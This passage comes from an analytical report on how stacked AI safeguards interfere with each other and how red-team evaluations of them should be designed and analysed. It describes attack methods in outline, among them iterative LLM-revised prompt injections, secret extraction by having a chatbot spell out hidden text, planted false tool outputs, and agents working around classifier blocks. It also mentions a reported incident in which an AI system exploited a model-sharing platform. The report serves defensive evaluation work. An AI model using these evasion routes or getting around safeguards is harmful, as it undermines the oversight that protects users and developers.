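Thirteen safeguards form 78 pairs. Even if none of them interact, testing each pair at the 5% level will produce about four false alarms on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Detecting a 10-point contrast would then take about 1,250 attempts per condition instead of 540. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes corrections for multiple tests as well as paired and clustered analyses.

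Using a first experiment to find suspicious pairs, then testing only those pairs with new prompts, often takes less testing. New prompts matter because the largest effects in a first experiment tend to be overestimates. In a preliminary test, Kaplan's harmful training lowered the rate of acceptable answers on one trait by about 18 points. Kaplan chose that trait for further study partly because of this result, and the drop was 12 points with new questions.

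Repeating an experiment can also lead to false alarms if the evaluator reports only the best result. Three separate tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by combining their three runs into one test.

### Showing that there is no important interference

A small experiment can miss a real conflict between two safeguards, so a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that they work well together. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, for example, could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

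An evaluator needs an equivalence test to support a claim of no important interference. Before the experiment, the evaluator decides how large a difference would matter, for example 5 points above the Bliss prediction. Afterward, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the measured and predicted ASR. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The interval is 90% because the method tests each side separately at the 5% level.

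Testing for antagonism only requires an upper limit on how far the stack's ASR exceeds the Bliss prediction. If the true ASRs are 80% with no safeguards, 40% and 20% with each safeguard alone, and 10% with both, about 365 attempts per condition give an 80% chance of ruling out an excess of 5 points. Failing the test would not prove interference, because shared weaknesses can also raise the stack's ASR above the prediction.

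The evaluator should set the limit before seeing the data, because a wide enough limit lets almost any result pass. Kaplan used a limit of 5 points in planning but acknowledges not committing to it before the measurements.

### Replaying fixed attacks

If every condition faces the same attacks, differences in the results come from the safeguards or from random variation. Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to different models by replaying recorded sessions.

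The choice of attacks can still favor one condition. Attacks developed against A will make it look weak compared with B, while attacks developed against the undefended model may make both look strong. A fairer set would include equal numbers of attacks developed against A, B, the stack and the undefended model.

Replaying a fixed attack also underestimates what an attacker can do after learning how a system responds. Ma and colleagues used a language model to revise attacks over six rounds, giving it only the number of successes as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against the PIGuard filter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against another filter, ProtectAI. PIGuard therefore did better than ProtectAI against the fixed attack but worse against the revised ones.

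Ma and colleagues tested the defenses separately, but their results show how a fixed test could distort a verdict on a stack. PIGuard's ASR was zero under the fixed attack, so the Bliss prediction for any stack that includes it would also be zero. Any success against the stack would then look like antagonism, even if PIGuard was just weaker than that result suggested.

### Giving attackers equal budgets

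When an evaluator searches for new attacks in each condition, the results depend partly on how much effort goes into each search. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries per request and another had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also searched more against the safeguards than against the undefended model. They started each search against a safeguard with the prompts from the search against the undefended model, then continued from there. The extra search could make a safeguard look harmful.

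An equal budget means that the attacker has the same number of attempts, the same starting attacks, the same feedback, and the same computing power or working time in every condition. Feedback matters because an attacker who learns which safeguard blocked an attempt has an advantage over one who learns only that it failed.

Even with equal budgets, the number of tries can change the verdict. Suppose each try has an independent 80% chance of success with neither safeguard, 40% with A, 20% with B and 10% with both, which matches Bliss exactly. If the attacker gets ten tries and needs one success, the chances rise to nearly 100%, 99%, 89% and 65%. Bliss would predict 89% with both safeguards, not 65%, so they would appear strongly synergistic. The evaluator should therefore report results for several budgets, including a single try.

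### Combining both tests

A new search for attacks can find some that work only because the safeguards are combined, for example because one safeguard changes the text that another checks. An old set of attacks may contain none of these. But if new searches succeed more often against the stack than against B alone, the evaluator can't tell whether A interfered with B or the search against the stack found better attacks.

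The evaluator can investigate by replaying the final attacks from all four searches, including those that failed, in every condition. If the stack still does worse than B on the same attacks, interference is the more likely cause. If the difference disappears, the search probably caused it. In either case, the new searches still give a better estimate of the risk from an attacker with that budget.

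Replaying the final attacks in every condition adds little computation compared with the searches that find them. Searches for 100 requests in four conditions produce 400 final attacks, and running each once in every condition takes 1,600 runs. The searches would evaluate about 288,000 prompts if each tried 720 candidates, the median per request in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack.

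## Which of these methods do current safety evaluations use?

Published evaluations usually test safeguards one at a time, as a complete stack, or both. Few test enough combinations to show whether the safeguards interfere with each other. Official guidance accepts separate tests of each safeguard, and developers sometimes assume in their conclusions that one layer does not affect another.

### Nine evaluations compared

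Five evaluations from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the common designs. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* compared four simulated applications with different defenses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested six defenses to find out what keeps a chatbot from revealing secrets. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) added three defenses one after another. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) attacked teams of AI agents that check each other's work. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) ranked 13 guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

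The table compares them with four evaluations from earlier sections. "No" means that the main comparison did not include the test.

| Evaluation | Each safeguard alone | Full stack | One removed | All subsets | Order varied | Strength varied | Null model stated | False refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* | Two of four | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
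| Deep and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Output filter only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ramakrishnan and Balaji | One of three | Yes | Response check only | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *PlanFlip* | One of three | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| *SoK* | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Five stacks | Yes | Within each stack | In a few cases | No | Best member | Yes, as lost tasks |
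| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Guard model only | No | No | No | Overlap of failures | Yes |
| *Defenses at Odds* | Yes | Pairs | Yes | Yes, for pairs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | As two groups | Yes | Yes | Yes, for two groups | No | No | No | No |

The last four evaluations include all four measurements for at least one pair of safeguards, which is enough to calculate the Bliss independence prediction. Of the first five, only Deep and colleagues' evaluation does, if we treat the output filter as one safeguard and their other five defenses together as the second.

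None of the nine evaluations varied a safeguard's strength in its main comparison, and only *Defenses at Odds* systematically varied the order of the safeguards. None used Bliss independence, Loewe additivity or a response surface to judge a combination. Nine is a small sample, so other evaluations may use these methods, but their use does not seem to be routine.

### One configuration short of an answer

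*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* takes its categories from a list of ten major risks for language-model applications, maintained by the security community OWASP. Its author, Alexandre Maiorano, ran an automated scanner on four simulated applications. The first had no defenses. The second had a refusal filter that blocks eight known attack phrasings. The third had budget controls, which limit response length, model choice and requests per second. The fourth, the full stack, had both the filter and the budget controls, plus a login check for tools and a scrubber that removes passwords and personal data.

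The table shows how many signs of weakness the scanner found. All ten repeat runs gave the same counts because the simulated applications always respond the same way.

| Risk | No defenses | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
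| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The budget controls allow five requests per second and do not examine what a prompt says. They seem to stop jailbreaks because the scanner's earlier requests had used up that allowance, so the application rejected the later ones whatever they contained. When Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts slowly, the budget controls blocked none and the refusal filter blocked six. If an operator later raised the limit for heavy users, the change could therefore expose weaknesses that nobody had connected with the limit.

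As Maiorano acknowledges, this design cannot isolate interactions. A full factorial test of the refusal filter and the budget controls would have needed just one more application, with only those two defenses. The full stack can't replace it because it contains two extra defenses. Even with the additional application, the jailbreak results would have been little help, since either defense alone had already reduced the jailbreak count to zero.

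Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full stack's defenses. The block rates were the same as with the refusal filter alone, and Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. But a prompt counted as blocked only if the response contained the filter's fixed refusal message or an error code, so the test may have missed any refusals Gemini wrote in its own words.

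### How the order of testing assigns credit

Ramakrishnan and Balaji tested 847 attacks on systems that retrieve documents before answering, using seven models that were already old in 2025, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They added defenses one at a time, first a filter on the retrieved text, then a prompt structure that separates documents from instructions, and finally a check on the response.

| Defenses present | ASR | Harmless passages flagged |
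|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% |
| Filter and prompt structure | 23.4% | 6.4% |
| All three | 8.7% | 5.7% |

The defenses' apparent ranking depends on the order in which the researchers added them. Measured in percentage points, the response check looks weakest because it lowers the ASR by only 14.7 points, compared with 32.2 for the filter. However, it stops 63% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed at that stage, while the filter stops 44%. If the response check had come first and stopped the same fraction, it would have lowered the ASR by 46 points.

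Ramakrishnan and Balaji conclude that no single defense is adequate and that this validates the layered approach. But the four configurations they list test only one of the three defenses, the filter, by itself. Without results for the other two alone, we can't tell whether the combined result of 8.7% is better or worse than the three defenses' separate effects predict.

The last column is unusual because the share of harmless passages flagged fell from 8.2% to 5.7% as defenses were added. If each defense only added its own blocks, that share could not fall. The researchers say the response check lets the system recover from overly aggressive filtering, which would be a helpful interaction, the opposite of the extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. But this does not explain the earlier drop from 8.2% to 6.4%, because the prompt structure only rearranges text that the filter has already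 examined. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly with each added defense, ending at 94.3% of its original level.

### When one filter stops everything

Deep and colleagues gave a chatbot hidden instructions containing three secrets, including an authentication token. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. A separate system using the same model wrote ten attacks per round, for up to 500 rounds, and built on the attempts that had revealed the most.

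Five of the defenses eventually failed when tested alone. They were security rules in the prompt, screening of the user's message, delimiters, a priority order for instructions, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt. The weakest of these leaked most or all of the secrets by round 39 and the strongest by round 277. The sixth defense, an output filter, blocks any response that contains text from the hidden instructions. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each, and all six defenses together also leaked nothing.

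When the researchers removed the output filter from the full stack, 23 of 5,000 attacks (0.5%) leaked text, none of which contained a secret. This ablation suggests that the filter contributes only half a percentage point of protection. Yet the filter prevented every leak when used alone, which suggests that the other five defenses contribute nothing. Both impressions arise because the defenses overlap. The output filter alone and the other five together can each prevent almost all leaks, so either looks unnecessary when the other is present.

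The results also can't show whether the other defenses slightly weaken the output filter. The filter alone had an ASR of zero, so Bliss and the highest-single-agent rule both predict zero for the stack, and the stack's ASR was zero.

The finding of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching responses for text from the hidden instructions, which is also how the output filter decides what to block. They acknowledge that a response that disguised a secret, for example by spelling it out letter by letter, could get past both the filter and the leak check. They also sent no harmless requests, so they did not measure how often the filter blocks an ordinary answer that happens to repeat a phrase from the instructions. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its tools.

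Their comparison shows why a short test can mislead. Over 25 rounds, the repeated-rules defense leaked in 0.4% of attacks, and none of the leaks were serious. Over 277 rounds, it leaked in 3.8% of attacks, and one response revealed nearly everything.

### How a critic that misses attacks can look effective

In *PlanFlip*, a planner breaks a goal into steps, an executor carries them out, and a critic checks whether the work still serves the goal. All three are copies of the same model. The attacker tries to change the whole plan by slipping false information, disguised as a document or tool output, into the planner's input.

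Wang defines the attack success rate as the share of attacked runs in which the critic flags the plan as drifted or unsafe, so an attack counts as successful when the critic catches it. With GPT-4o, the rate was only 4% because the critic approved 96% of the attacked plans. Two other models rated the approved plans' faithfulness to the user's goal at 0.80 on average, compared with 1.00 for plans made without an attack. Wang recognizes this as a blind spot and reports the critic's approvals separately.

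The ablation nevertheless relies on the same success rate. Without a critic, there is no verdict to count, so Wang records every attack as successful. Adding the critic to the GPT-4o system seems to reduce successful attacks from 100% to 4%, although the critic missed nearly all the attacks. Because the definition of success changed when the critic was added, an evaluator would need a measure that does not depend on the critic to compare the two conditions, such as the judgments of the two outside models.

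Wang proposes two further defenses. One looks for the goal's keywords in each step, and the other compares the plan with one from a different model. The ablation only adds or removes the two together, and never tests them without the critic. With Qwen-Plus, they lowered the rate from 69% to 62%, a difference of about two runs out of 32. That is far too small to support Wang's description of the gains as "additive."

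Separate detection rates are more informative, but they cover only attacked runs. The comparison with a different model caught 71% to 89% of attacks on GPT-4o, depending on the type of attack. It also flagged every run for two types of attack on DeepSeek-R1, even though those attacks had not changed DeepSeek-R1's plans. It would probably have flagged the same plans without an attack, so some of its high detection rate may come from false alarms.

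### Ranking guardrails one at a time

*SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge," is a survey with a large experiment. The researchers tested 13 guardrail variants against nine attacks and measured attack success, delay, memory use and false refusals. The average attack success rate (ASR) across the nine attacks was 23.7% for Llama 3 8B without a guardrail and 13.5% with the most protective one.

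This helps in choosing one guardrail but not a pair, since the two highest-ranked ones may miss the same attacks. The researchers promise insights into "optimizing defense combinations" in the abstract, but they tested no combinations of guardrails. They did test some guardrails in two positions. A version of WildGuard that checks the user's prompt gave an average ASR of 14.3% and refused more than 10% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A version that also reads the model's response gave 15.8% and refused fewer than 5%. The experiment does not show how the two versions would perform together.

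Llama 3 has its own safety training, so each test also combines that training with a guardrail. The result for SmoothLLM looks like a severe reversal. SmoothLLM changes random characters in copies of a prompt, like the perturbation aggregator in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. On 600 fixed prompts from multi-turn attacks, the ASR was 22.7% without SmoothLLM and 89.3% with it, an increase of about 400 successful attacks.

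Random variation can't explain a difference that large. The changed characters might make harmful requests harder for the model to recognize. A scoring problem could also explain the difference, because the judge counted every answer that got past SmoothLLM as fully harmful. When Llama Guard checked the prompts, 96.7% of the same attacks passed the guardrail and only 22.0% succeeded. Wang, Ji and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM works mainly against attacks that add strings of nonsense, which would explain why it didn't help but not why harm increased.

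This one suspicious result also determines SmoothLLM's place in the ranking. SmoothLLM has the worst average ASR of all the guardrails, 30.3%, but without that result its average would be 23.0%, slightly better than the 23.8% for the model without a guardrail.

### Adding up separate tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models and advises developers on how to test them. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The evidence can include attacks by a red team, a group hired to break the safeguards, on "either all safeguards combined or individual components." Because the wording is "either/or", a developer could satisfy it without comparing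 the combined safeguards with the individual components.

The institute also helped write *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a detailed example of how to use separate results. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant has refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks and account bans. It measures protection by how long it takes someone to get harmful requests answered.

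The developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, the red team faces only the other safeguards. When the system would have banned a red teamer, it notifies them and adds a time penalty to their score instead. A different team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and this time determines the penalty.

If a red-teamer spends 40 hours evading the classifiers, triggers five bans, and needs six hours to replace each banned account, the estimated total is 40 + 5 × 6 = 70 hours. This sum works as a null model, although Clymer and colleagues do not call it one. It assumes that the bans and the other safeguards together delay an attacker by the sum of their separate delays.

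The assumption could make the 70-hour estimate too high or too low. An attacker who opens many accounts at once might need less time for each and could spread suspicious requests among them so that few are banned. The real total would then be below 70 hours, and the developer would overestimate the protection. An attacker who fears losing the last account might work more slowly, which would make the real total higher. The penalty gives red-teamers a reason to avoid bans, so the test captures some but not all of this behavior.

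There are good reasons to test safeguards separately. Red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses, and their results vary more. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute adds that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Clymer and colleagues' outline includes claims that each separate evaluation is conservative, meaning that it does not overstate the protection, but no similar claim about adding the results together, the step that interference would affect.

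Updates create a similar gap. The hypothetical developer retrains both the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks, and can also test this patching separately. But *Defenses at Odds* found that later training can weaken earlier protection. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having the red team keep attacking the system after its release.

### What developers publish

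Anthropic has made an unusually clear argument from layering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. At their launch, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found little misaligned behavior, such as deception, in Mythos 5, and inferred that the level in Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same.

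In ordinary conversations, it is reasonable to infer that a model tested without classifiers will behave the same way with them, since classifiers do not change the model's weights. The inference is weaker for an agent working on a long task. If a classifier blocks one of its steps, the agent may look for a way around the block, and a test without classifiers would never put it in that situation.

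Access to both products could also make interference easier to study, because an evaluator could send them identical prompts and measure what the extra classifiers change. That would provide two of the four measurements needed to test whether the classifiers and the safety training interfere with each other. The other two require a version of the model without safety training.

Anthropic says it tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, so they sometimes block harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, it kept most of the restrictions but allowed some searches for software vulnerabilities. Because the model and the range of blocked requests changed together, comparing the two releases can show whether users are safer, but not how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the safeguards.

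OpenAI has tested its safeguards as a whole against a past attack. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards then used in its products would have prevented an incident in which an AI system exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This kind of test is valuable because the attack was real, but it covers only one route of attack and does not show whether one layer or several would have stopped it.

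OpenAI also listed stronger safeguards for Astra, including training to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. It said it had scaled up tests of how well its safeguards withstand attack. Adding a safeguard can make a stack worse, so a longer list is not in itself evidence of more protection.

According to OpenAI, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refused fewer harmless ones. Improvement on both measures rules out the possibility that Astra is merely stricter, but comparing two models does not show how Astra's safeguards affect each other. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports that OpenAI expects its monitoring to sometimes interrupt legitimate work during long tasks.

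Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can argue a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, but once the model has those abilities, the argument has to rest on the safeguards. Any error in combining the safeguards' separate results then becomes an error in the safety case.

### Is it enough to test the whole system?

A developer could avoid most of these problems by testing only the complete system. Users and attackers encounter the whole stack, so its ASR and false refusal rate include every interaction. The developer needs no null model and can put all the testing effort into the configuration people will use. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red teams should prioritize the safety of the whole system over the robustness of the model alone.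 Complete systems also need more scrutiny than they have received. Attackers can try to defeat a series of safeguards stage by stage, and McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues note in *STACK* that few researchers have evaluated or attacked such systems.

This argument is persuasive for deciding whether to release a fixed system, provided that the test includes harmless tasks. Without them, the developer might approve a system like Chen and colleagues' four-safeguard agent, which resisted every attack in the main test because it could hardly act.

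But developers keep changing their systems, and two stacks with the same result can respond very differently to a change. Suppose every attack succeeds against an undefended model, and two stacks each reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to 1%.

| | Stack 1 | Stack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1% | 10% |
| B alone | 100% | 10% |
| Both | 1% | 1% |
| After an update disables A | 100% | 10% |

Before the update, an end-to-end test gives the same result for both stacks. Only the separate results show that Stack 1 depends entirely on A. The developer can also use them to decide what to repair. If the ASR of Stack 1 is too high, improving A is the obvious choice, because B has done nothing so far.

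Repeating the end-to-end test after every update would reveal the damage in this example immediately, but smaller losses are harder to find. To detect an increase from 1% to 2% with 80% power, the developer would need about 2,300 independent attempts before the update and another 2,300 after it. Even then, the test wouldn't show which safeguard caused the increase.

A dominant safeguard can also hide the failure of all the others. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the measured ASR was zero both for the output filter alone and for the full stack. If an update had disabled the other five defenses, the same end-to-end test would probably still have measured zero. The developer would discover the problem only when the output filter failed too, for example against an attacker who had the chatbot spell out its secrets in code.

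Testing each safeguard only on its own would miss the extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack and the deleted delimiters in Chen and colleagues' agent. Developers should use the end-to-end result to decide whether a particular version is safe enough to release. Testing with individual safeguards removed is worth the extra effort when the developer expects to change the system or needs to find out why the result was bad.
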